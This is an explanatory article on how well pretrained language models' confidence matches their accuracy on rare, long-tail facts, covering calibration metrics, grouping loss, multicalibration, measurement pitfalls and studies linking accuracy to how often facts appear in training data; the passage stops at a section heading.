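# Calibration of pretrained language models on rare and long-tail knowledge

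## What do calibration and long-tail knowledge mean?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each way it might continue. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Long-tail knowledge consists of facts that few documents record, such as the birthplace of a minor cartoonist. Several research groups have found that language models are well calibrated on average, at least before developers turn them into assistants. But these averages don't show how well calibrated the models are on obscure questions, where readers are often least able to catch a mistake.

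### Base models and post-training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. At every step the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. Many places could follow "She was born in", and the model scores best when the probability it gives each place roughly matches how often that place follows such words. To generate text, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

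Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and is not yet trained to behave as an assistant. Researchers therefore often put a few solved examples before a question for the model to continue the pattern (few-shot prompting). Post-training is any training after pretraining. It usually includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Pretraining and post-training reward different things, so a finding about calibration is hard to interpret without knowing whether it concerns a base model or a post-trained one.

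### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the definitions that much later work uses. Their example is a set of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8: if the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

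No finite test can check calibration exactly, because hardly any two answers have the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it are bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few questions.

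The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It averages the gaps and weights each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in bin $m$.

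Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 at 0.5, and 24 of those (60%) are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10. A model is overconfident on a stated set of questions if its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy there, and underconfident if its mean confidence is below its accuracy. This model is overconfident by ten percentage points on the first 60 questions and underconfident by ten on the other 40. Over all 100, its mean confidence is 0.74 and its accuracy is 0.72, a gap of only two points, because the errors in the two bins partly cancel.

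The ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, uses ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Small differences between ECEs from different papers are therefore not very meaningful.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.202. Correcting its two confidence levels to 0.8 and 0.6 would lower the score to 0.192. A confidence of 0.5 for every answer would score 0.25.

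Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also depends on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model assigned 0.72 to all 100 answers, its confidence would not help anyone choose which answers to trust, yet its ECE would be zero. Its Brier score would be about 0.202. Part of that score is grouping loss, which arises because questions with the same confidence differ in how likely they are to be answered correctly.

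### Ways of reading confidence off a model

A language model gives probabilities for tokens, which researchers combine into a confidence for a whole answer in different ways. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, started from the product of the answer's token probabilities, which is the probability that the model generates exactly that string. Other researchers take a mean, so that an answer does not score low just because it is long. For example, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) scores the names of entities, such as people, places and works, by the mean logarithm of their token probabilities.

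Whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident can depend on whether its confidence in an answer is the mean or the product of the token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.70 and the product is 0.243. (Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.62.) If answers like this one are right half the time, the model is overconfident by the mean and underconfident by the product. In a name or a date, a single token may determine the fact while its neighbours only complete the spelling. The high probabilities of those neighbours then raise the mean even when the model is unsure of the fact.

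One weakness of the product is that it splits the probability of an answer among all its wordings. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a character had practised for months for a driving test. The correct description of the character got a probability of 0.04 when worded as "devoted" and 0.94 when worded as "dedicated".

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways. The researcher labels the options with letters and reads the probability the model gives each letter, so every answer is one token long. But these probabilities are relative to the other options, so a model can put 90% on option B because the others are absurd, without much evidence for B. Kadavath and colleagues ran into this limit when they replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even their largest model, a base model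 with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely.

Agreement between samples can be used to measure a model's confidence on open questions. The researcher samples many answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups them by meaning. If 14 of 20 answers give the same year of birth, the confidence in that year is 0.70. This requires generating 20 answers instead of one, and a method for deciding when two answers mean the same thing.

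One can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number as text, so it need not match the probabilities with which the model picked its answer. Kadavath and colleagues tried training their models to do this, but saw no major gains in early experiments and moved on to other methods.

One of those other methods, called P(True), uses the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true. The model first proposes an answer. It is then shown the question with that answer and asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability it assigns to (A) is taken as its confidence. Without solved examples in the prompt, this number was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated. It also separated right from wrong short answers better when the prompt included several of the model's other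 attempts at the same question.

### Head, tail and popularity proxies

A few entities account for a large share of what people write and read, and most appear rarely. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 18,000 questions, ranks entities by popularity and divides them into three groups. The top entities that together account for a third of all popularity form the head, those that account for the next third form the torso, and the rest form the tail. For titles in the film database IMDb, with popularity measured by votes, the head has 767 titles, the torso has 4,113, and the tail has more than 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the total. The tail therefore includes titles that are not obscure, such as the 5,000th most popular.

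Other researchers define the tail differently. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for describing rare entities in three languages, notes that no definition is widely accepted. It counts the claims about each entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and defines the tail as entities that fall below a cut-off and have a Wikipedia page in only one of the three languages. *Beyond Questions* (2026) groups its entities by the same kind of count: 62% have fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, 33% have 20 to 49, and 5% have 50 or more. A result for "tail entities" in one paper may therefore concern entities that another paper would put in the middle.

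Individual facts can be rare too, even when they are about a famous person, and a fact that is well documented in one language may be almost absent from another. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) groups long-tail knowledge into four overlapping kinds: languages and dialects, cultures and regions, specialist domains, and time. Low-resource languages, which have little text in the pretraining data, are an example of the first kind.

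What researchers would ideally like to know is how often the training data documented a given fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) comes close, by counting the pretraining documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. Most studies cannot do this. Many developers keep their training data private, and linking names to entities across billions of tokens is expensive even when the data are public. So researchers use popularity proxies, and these do not all stand for the same thing:

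- Wikipedia page views measure how much attention the public pays to an entity. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used monthly views as a stand-in for how often people discuss an entity on the web.
- Hyperlink counts measure how often other Wikipedia pages refer to an entity. The question set EntityQuestions rests on them.
- The number of Wikidata statements measures how much editors have recorded about an entity, whether or not anyone reads it.
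- Votes and ratings, as on IMDb, measure the interest of one site's users.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested page views as a proxy for how often entities appear in training data. They counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens of public training data behind the OLMo models. The rank correlation between page views and mentions (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation) averaged 0.76 across five types of entity, but only 0.10 among the least-mentioned entities.

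Some of that drop is expected, because the sample contained only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. Sampling the extremes inflates the overall correlation, and correlations usually shrink within a narrow range. Even among the most-mentioned entities, the correlation was just 0.41. Still, it seems that page views can be used to distinguish head entities from tail entities but are a poor guide to which of two rare entities is rarer.

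### Where the claim of good calibration comes from

In 2020, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 gave on question-answering tasks were well calibrated, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Some of the systems they discuss, such as UnifiedQA, had been further trained on question answering, so the result is not only about base models. Guo and colleagues had also found, mainly with image classifiers, that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated.

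Kadavath and colleagues reported the opposite trend two years later. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several sets of multiple-choice questions, including BIG Bench and MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to an option's letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. The format mattered a good deal, and including "none of the above" as an option made calibration worse. On true/false versions of the BIG Bench questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, except at the extremes of confidence, where it was overconfident.

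OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the claim widely known. It describes the pretrained GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" and says that post-training reduced the calibration. It supports this with two reliability diagrams, one for the base model and one for the post-trained model, on the same subset of MMLU, again using the probabilities of the letters A to D. Later results are mixed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also found base models well calibrated, using agreement between sampled answers as the measure of confidence, but *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found a lower ECE in post-trained Qwen3 models than in their base versions.

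Such results are averages over a test set, so they depend on its mix of questions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* notes that common question sets such as Natural Questions often consist mostly of questions about popular entities. The Anthropic curves and OpenAI diagrams don't separate questions by how often the training data documented the answer, so a bin at 80% confidence can mix well-known and obscure facts. Calibration within every group of a chosen collection, which theorists call multicalibration, is a stronger property than the overall calibration these diagrams show.

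## How can good average calibration hide errors on rare facts?

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all at 70% confidence. Of these, 900 concern well-known entities and are right 75% of the time. The other 100 concern rare entities and are right 25% of the time. That makes 675 + 25 = 700 right answers, or exactly 70%.

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
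| Head | 900 | 70% | 75% | −5 points |
| Tail | 100 | 70% | 25% | +45 points |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The ECE is zero, and the only point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. Yet the model is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the tail and underconfident by 5 on the head. Someone who asked it only about minor cartoonists would get wrong answers 75% of the time, compared with the 30% implied by its confidence.

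### How the errors cancel

When average calibration is perfect at some level of confidence $c$, the errors of the groups at that level, weighted by size, add up to zero:

$$\sum_g w_g \,(c - a_g) = 0$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the answers and $a_g$ is its accuracy. The head in the example is nine times as large as the tail, so 5 points of underconfidence in the head offset 45 points of overconfidence in the tail. If the tail made up only 1% of the answers, less than half a point of underconfidence in the head would offset the same error, so a small group can be badly miscalibrated while the large group is almost perfectly calibrated.

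The equation also gives perfect average calibration if the tail is underconfident by 27 points and the head is overconfident by 3. So we can't tell from good average calibration whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on rare facts.

Errors on common and rare facts would usually cancel exactly in every bin only by coincidence, unless a developer had adjusted the model's confidence to match its overall accuracy. But errors on a small group can go unnoticed even without cancellation. If the model were perfectly calibrated on common facts and 45 points overconfident on rare facts, which make up 10% of the questions, the ECE would be only 0.045.

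Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, call this the "cancellation effect". They propose measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level within each group, and then averaging the gaps. They prove that the result is never smaller than the ECE. In the 900/100 example it is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09. This is higher than the ECE of zero, but still far below the tail's own gap of 0.45, because the tail counts for only a tenth of the average. Assessing calibration on rare facts therefore requires looking at the tail's gap separately.

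Errors of this kind are common in image classifiers. Xiong and colleagues tested 504 of them and measured how close each image was to its ten nearest neighbours in the data. They then compared accuracy on isolated and typical images that had received similar confidence. The difference was statistically significant in over 80% of the models, and most models were less accurate on the isolated images. An isolated image differs from a rarely documented fact, though, so the study doesn't show that language models have the same problem.

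In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found that an instruction-tuned model's calibration curve for birth dates was close to the diagonal overall but further from it for less popular people. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) studied twelve language models, which they describe as "base models from different families", on four benchmarks. Some combinations of model and benchmark had distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence, while others had much the same calibration error throughout.

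*Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, reports a low pooled calibration error that hides errors of up to 0.091 on individual question sources. At all three model sizes, the model was overconfident on a Norwegian quiz and a multilingual version of MMLU, and underconfident on grammar. Grouping the same results by language gave errors of up to 0.067, mostly because the mix of tasks differed between languages. Comparisons of head and tail facts can mislead in the same way. If the head questions ask mainly for capitals and the tail questions mainly for birth dates, a difference in calibration may have little to do with rarity.

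### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score alone does not reveal the problem. The model in the example scores 0.21, which is also the expected score for a model whose 1,000 answers each really had a 70% chance of being right.

What differs is where the score comes from. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, showed how to split it into three parts. Let $S$ be the model's confidence in an answer and $Y$ the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Let $C$ be the accuracy over all answers with that confidence, and $Q$ the chance that an answer to this particular question is right. Then:

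$$\underbrace{E[(S-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Calibration loss is the part of the loss that a reliability diagram can show. Grouping loss is the variance in the true chance of a correct answer among questions with the same confidence. Irreducible loss would remain even if the model's confidence equalled the true chance on every question.

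Suppose that every head question in the example has a 75% chance of a right answer and every tail question a 25% chance. The calibration loss is zero, because both $S$ and $C$ are 0.7. The grouping loss is:

$$0.9 \times (0.70-0.75)^2 + 0.1 \times (0.70-0.25)^2 = 0.00225 + 0.02025 = 0.0225$$

The irreducible loss is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 in both groups, and the parts add up to 0.21. The tail holds 10% of the questions but accounts for 90% of the grouping loss, because squaring gives large errors more weight. If the model had instead used a confidence of 0.75 for the head and 0.25 for the tail, its expected score would have fallen to 0.1875. (Kull and Flach add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles all these figures. By their convention the grouping loss is 0.045.)

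In practice nobody observes $Q$. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) prove in *Beyond calibration* that the differences in accuracy between known groups give a lower bound on the grouping loss. The bound can be loose because questions within a group may also differ. Suppose the model always gets 25 of the 100 tail questions right and the other 75 wrong. The tail's accuracy is still 25%, but the total grouping loss rises to about 0.041 and the irreducible loss falls to about 0.169.

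Taken to its limit, this argument makes the word "irreducible" a little misleading for factual questions. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer is either right or wrong, so $Q$ is 1 or 0 and no irreducible loss is left. The irreducible loss depends on how finely we describe the questions. If we describe them only as "head" or "tail", it is the uncertainty that remains once we know which group a question belongs to.

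The split also explains why the usual form of recalibration does not solve the problem. It adjusts each answer's confidence based only on the original confidence, so it treats all answers at 70% alike. In the example, it would leave them at 70% because that already matches their average accuracy. Perez-Lebel and colleagues saw this in image classifiers tested on paintings, toys and other unusual renditions of familiar objects. After recalibration, one of the models was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others.

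They also tested BART, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge the topic of a question. They found grouping loss on topics absent from the fine-tuning data, but no evidence of it on topics in that data. This suggests that the problem grows as questions differ more from what a model learned, though the experiment tested classification by a fine-tuned model, not recall of rare facts by a base model. Correcting confidence separately for each group can reduce grouping loss if one can tell which group a question belongs to.

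### Low accuracy is not miscalibration

A model can know little about rare entities and still be well calibrated on them. If its confidence on the 100 tail questions had been 25%, it would have been perfectly calibrated there despite getting three in four wrong. Calibration depends on whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does, so a chart showing only that accuracy is lower for less popular entities doesn't measure it.

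Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give an example with weather forecasts. A forecaster predicts rain with probability 0.8 on each of ten days in city A and 0.2 on each of ten days in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are well calibrated in both cities.

Calibration and knowledge can also change independently. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) point out in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* that correcting confidence scores after a model answers does not alter its weights. The answers therefore stay as accurate as before. A developer could make a model perfectly calibrated on minor cartoonists without teaching it any of their birthplaces. That would still be useful, since a reader who sees 25% confidence knows to check elsewhere.

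### Multicalibration

To define multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first specify a collection of groups, $\mathcal{C}$, and a tolerance, $\alpha$. The model is multicalibrated if, for every group $G$ in the collection and every level of confidence $v$:

$$\left| P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = v,\ \text{question in } G) - v \right| \le \alpha$$

The full definition lets the condition fail for a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because some confidence levels may occur too rarely to check. With head and tail as the groups, the model in the 900/100 example meets the requirement only with a tolerance of at least 0.45.

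The groups may overlap. A question in Swahili about the birthplace of a minor cartoonist could belong to "rare entities", "Swahili" and "birthplaces", and the model would have to be calibrated on all three. This would not ensure that it was calibrated on Swahili questions about the birthplaces of rare entities, unless that combination were also a group in the collection.

A model can't learn to be calibrated on every possible group of questions from a finite sample. Some of those groups contain a single question, so the model's confidence would have to equal the exact chance of a right answer on every question. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that are reasonably large and that a simple procedure can identify from the information at hand.

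Even then, small groups require many labelled examples. If the smallest group makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population, the number of examples that suffices for the algorithm grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^{3/2}$. Going from a group of 10% to one of 1% raises it about 32-fold. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a practical method may need far fewer examples, but it suggests why the far tail is difficult.

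Manggala and colleagues adapt the idea to question answering. Their groups don't overlap, and they can depend on the model's answer as well as the question, since a user sees both when deciding whether to trust the answer. Groups defined by whether the answer is right would be useless, because the user doesn't know that yet. The definition leaves open whether pretraining alone makes a model calibrated on groups such as rare entities.

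### Four measurement traps

Some common ways of measuring calibration make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. They are especially likely to mislead on rare facts, where test sets are often small and many of the model's answers are wrong.

#### Looking only at wrong answers

Every wrong answer has an accuracy of zero, so any confidence above zero looks like overconfidence when wrong answers are considered alone. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 50 at 50% confidence and gets 25 right. Its mean confidence is about 57% on the 30 wrong answers and about 76% on the 70 right ones. By the same reasoning, the model would appear underconfident by 24 points on the right answers.

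Comparing groups only on cases where the predicted event didn't happen is no better. In the weather example, the forecast for the days that stayed dry was an 80% chance of rain in city A and 20% in city B. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine the mayor of A complaining that her sunny days were just as sunny as B's, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. Similarly, a calibrated model will tend to be more confident in its wrong answers about famous entities than in those about obscure ones.

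Confidence on wrong answers is still worth reporting next to confidence on right answers, because the difference shows how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, reports both for LLaMA3, along with the overall gap between accuracy and confidence. Only the overall gap shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

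#### Sorting questions by how often the model got them right

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and reports 50% confidence every time. A researcher samples four answers to each question and labels a question "hard" if at most one of them is right. By chance alone, about 31% of the questions will get this label. The model's observed accuracy on them will average 20%, so it will seem overconfident by 30 points. It will seem underconfident by 30 points on the "easy" questions, those with three or four right answers. If the researcher sampled four new answers to each question, the model's accuracy would be about 50% on both groups.

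Overconfidence on hard questions may be real. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked post-trained models to state their confidence, found overconfidence on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test and underconfidence on SciQ, a set of science questions. Both sets existed before the models answered them, which avoids the problem of choosing questions by their outcomes. Still, the gap between confidence and accuracy is calculated from accuracy, so plotting the gap against accuracy tends to produce a slope even when differences in accuracy are due to luck.

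A fairer test defines difficulty independently of whether the model answered correctly. The same paper includes tasks whose difficulty depends on a quantity called the radius. On the tasks with the smallest radius, which were the hardest, the models stated a mean confidence of 34.2%, and their actual success rate was lower. For rare facts, popularity proxies such as page views and link counts also provide an independent measure of difficulty.

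#### Testing on questions that a model has failed

Benchmark designers who want difficult questions may keep only those that an existing model gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with 70% confidence and get 70% right, and a designer keeps the 300 that the first model got wrong. If the first model repeats its answers, it is now 0% accurate at 70% confidence. The second model's accuracy will also fall if the two tend to get the same questions wrong. If it gets 40% of the 300 right, it will look overconfident by 30 points, while on the 700 discarded questions it would be underconfident by about 13.

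Selecting test questions that models fail is harder to spot than averaging over wrong answers, because the selection happens before the test begins. Such a set will probably contain many rare facts, so the result may look like evidence about the tail when much of it comes from the selection. A set chosen by popularity alone doesn't have this problem, because it also includes the rare questions that models get right.

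#### Comparing the ECE of a large group with that of a small one

The ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's answers fall evenly into ten bins, with confidences of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Its expected ECE is about 0.03 with 900 answers about common facts and about 0.10 with 100 answers about rare facts. A reader could easily conclude that the model is three times worse calibrated on rare facts, when the whole difference comes from the number of questions.

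In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a million test sets of 200 predictions each, using a perfectly calibrated model with confidences resembling those of an image classifier. The standard ECE with 15 bins still came out well above zero. ECE can also be too low, because errors can cancel inside wide bins, but the upward bias was most severe for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers did better than bins of equal width.

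Equal sample sizes do not entirely remove the difficulty. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the upward bias in ECE depends on a model's accuracy. Chance variation is greatest when about half the answers are right and much smaller when nearly all are. If a calibrated model is 95% accurate on the head and 50% accurate on the tail, the tail will tend to have the higher ECE even with the same number of questions.

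One remedy is to estimate the correction on some of the answers and evaluate it on others, as *V-ECE* (2026) does. A poorly estimated correction can then only lower the measured error. A simpler check is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in the tail, which keeps its sign and has no upward bias. With 100 independent answers and an accuracy of 25%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the 45-point gap in the example would be unmistakable, but a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Errors within the tail can still cancel, however, for example if the model is overconfident about rare people and underconfident about rare places.

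Splitting the tail further would reveal such errors, but anyone who tries enough splits will find a group that looks badly calibrated by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method searches for badly calibrated groups automatically. It could in principle isolate each question and treat its outcome as a pattern, so they penalise very small neighbourhoods and check the results on separate data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues likewise choose the groups on one part of the data and measure them on another, and they subtract the grouping loss expected from chance alone.

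## How does accuracy depend on how often a fact was documented?

Language models answer factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents mention the answer. Researchers have found this in both base and post-trained models, and a retraining experiment indicates that the documents are at least part of the cause. Estimates of how far accuracy falls on rare facts, and how much larger models help there, depend a good deal on how researchers count facts and test for them.

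### Counting documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The researchers found them by running entity linking over 2.1 terabytes of training data. Entity linking recognises names in text and matches each to a database entry. They did this for thousands of questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and tested two families of base models, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion).

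On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model got about 25% of questions right when around 10 documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The other models also did better as the number of documents rose, and the results on Natural Questions were similar.

These counts are rough. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and the rest were no help. If that 33% holds for rare and common facts alike, the true counts are about a third of the reported ones and the trend is the same, but nobody checked whether it does. The researchers also dropped questions with no matching documents, so the results don't cover facts that seem to be missing from the training data.

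### Using popularity instead

*When Not to Trust Language Models* measured popularity by page views instead of document counts, so it could include models with private training data. On its PopQA questions, GPT-Neo 20B, a base model, scored 25% overall, and davinci-003, a post-trained version of OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 35%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, they scored 16% and 19%.

The relationship between popularity and accuracy also depended on the kind of question. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity for questions about who directed a film. For questions about which country something was in, accuracy was high and had no clear relationship with popularity, probably because models can often guess a country from a name.

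Sun and colleagues found the same decline on *Head-to-Tail*. GPT-4, a post-trained model, answered 40.3% of head questions correctly, 33.4% of torso questions and 19.0% of tail questions. LLaMA 65B, a base model, scored 25.9%, 18.7% and 8.7%. Accuracy did not vary consistently with how common the type of fact was (such as a birthplace or a sister college).

Sun and colleagues divided entities into head, torso and tail by their popularity within each subject, so the head of a niche subject can still be obscure. GPT-4 got only 15.8% of the head questions about academic research right, compared with 59.3% of those about films. Even the most popular entities in academic research may appear in few training documents.

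Accuracy doesn't always fall for less popular entities, at least when researchers score the statements a model generates about an entity. *Beyond Questions* reports precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that they cover. GPT-5.4's precision was 69% on the least popular entities and 62% on the most popular, while its recall rose with popularity from 34% to 47%. A model that generates only statements in which it has fairly high confidence could show this pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the more usual pattern, with precision rising with popularity from 37% to 48%. Both models are post-trained.

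### What retraining shows

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* gives some evidence that rare facts are harder for models because of the training data, and not because, for example, questions about them are more confusing. People given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents. GPT-Neo models also did better on these questions when the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer.

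The researchers then changed the training data. They trained a base model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that matched any of these questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Because both models were tested on the same questions, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the drop.

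The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. This made it slightly worse overall, but probably doesn't account for such a large drop.

The experiment provides less evidence about the tail. The first model was already doing poorly on questions with few documents, so deleting those documents made little difference. The experiment also compared having all of the matching documents with having none. To learn how much a model gains when a fact goes from one document to ten, researchers would have to add or remove documents in small steps.

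### Following facts through training

Small models trained on fully searchable text allow closer study. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 base models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They recorded which entities each passage mentioned, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and when the passage appeared in training.

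One study tested a 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps and checked which facts it had gained or lost since the previous test. The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared in one to ten passages and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. The higher rate of forgetting for frequent facts may be partly because a model can only forget what it has already learned, but even frequent repetition doesn't guarantee that a model will retain a fact.

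Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight base models with 172 to 432 million parameters, also on Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that mention both entities in a fact. To test a model, they gave it a set of complete statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with other cities, and checked whether it assigned the highest probability to the true one. They then fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer:

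$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is the number of sentences and $\alpha$ measures how efficiently a model learns from them. The best model, with 360 million parameters, had an $\alpha$ of 0.12. Its curve gives an accuracy of 12% with no matching sentences, 19% with one, 34% with 10 and 49% with 100. Each tenfold increase in $1+x$ removes about 24% of the remaining errors.

The curve fits poorly for the most frequently documented facts. It gives an accuracy of 62% for facts documented in 1,000 sentences and 78% for those in 100,000, but the model was right on 85% of facts documented in at least 1,024 sentences.

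### Where counts and proxies fail

#### Aliases

An entity can have several names and share them with other entities. "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. Gottesman and colleagues found that when they searched for an entity's full name with matching capitals, 84% of the passages retrieved were about that entity. When they ignored capitals and also searched for the entity's other names, the share fell to 27%. With their own method, which uses links and context, it stayed above 97%.

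Accuracy also depends on which name the question uses for a person or thing. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked ten base models and three post-trained ones about the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B, a base model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the less standard name worked better. The same model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro, but the right one when the question called him Pepillo II. Changes in spelling or punctuation mattered less than a different name or an abbreviation.

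Common entities tend to have common names, so it's hard to tell whether the entity's frequency or the name's frequency makes a question easier. Nishida and colleagues used partial correlations, which measure how closely accuracy follows one count after removing what the other count predicts. For Pythia-12B, the partial correlation was 0.14 for the entity's frequency and 0.07 for the name's. When the question used the entity's standard Wikipedia title, the name's frequency had almost no independent correlation with accuracy. With alternative names, both counts correlated with accuracy, and for the largest model, OLMo 2 32B, the correlation was stronger for the name's frequency (0.11) than for the entity's (0.07).

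These correlations are all small, so much besides frequency affects whether an answer is right. But they suggest that when a user refers to a well-documented entity by an unusual name, accuracy can drop somewhat, as if the entity were rare.

#### Paraphrase

A text can state a fact without naming both entities in the same sentence, for instance by writing "he was born there" instead of "Dante was born in Florence". Christoph and colleagues' sentence counts miss such cases. Counting whole documents catches more of them, but also includes documents that mention Dante and Florence without mentioning his birth.

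Page views are a less direct measure of how often a fact was documented, because they are the same for every fact about an entity. A film star's page views are just as high when the question is about a little-known early job. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone. Counting joint mentions is especially important for rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counts of a single entity stopped predicting accuracy when fewer than five documents mentioned both.

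#### Facts that models can infer

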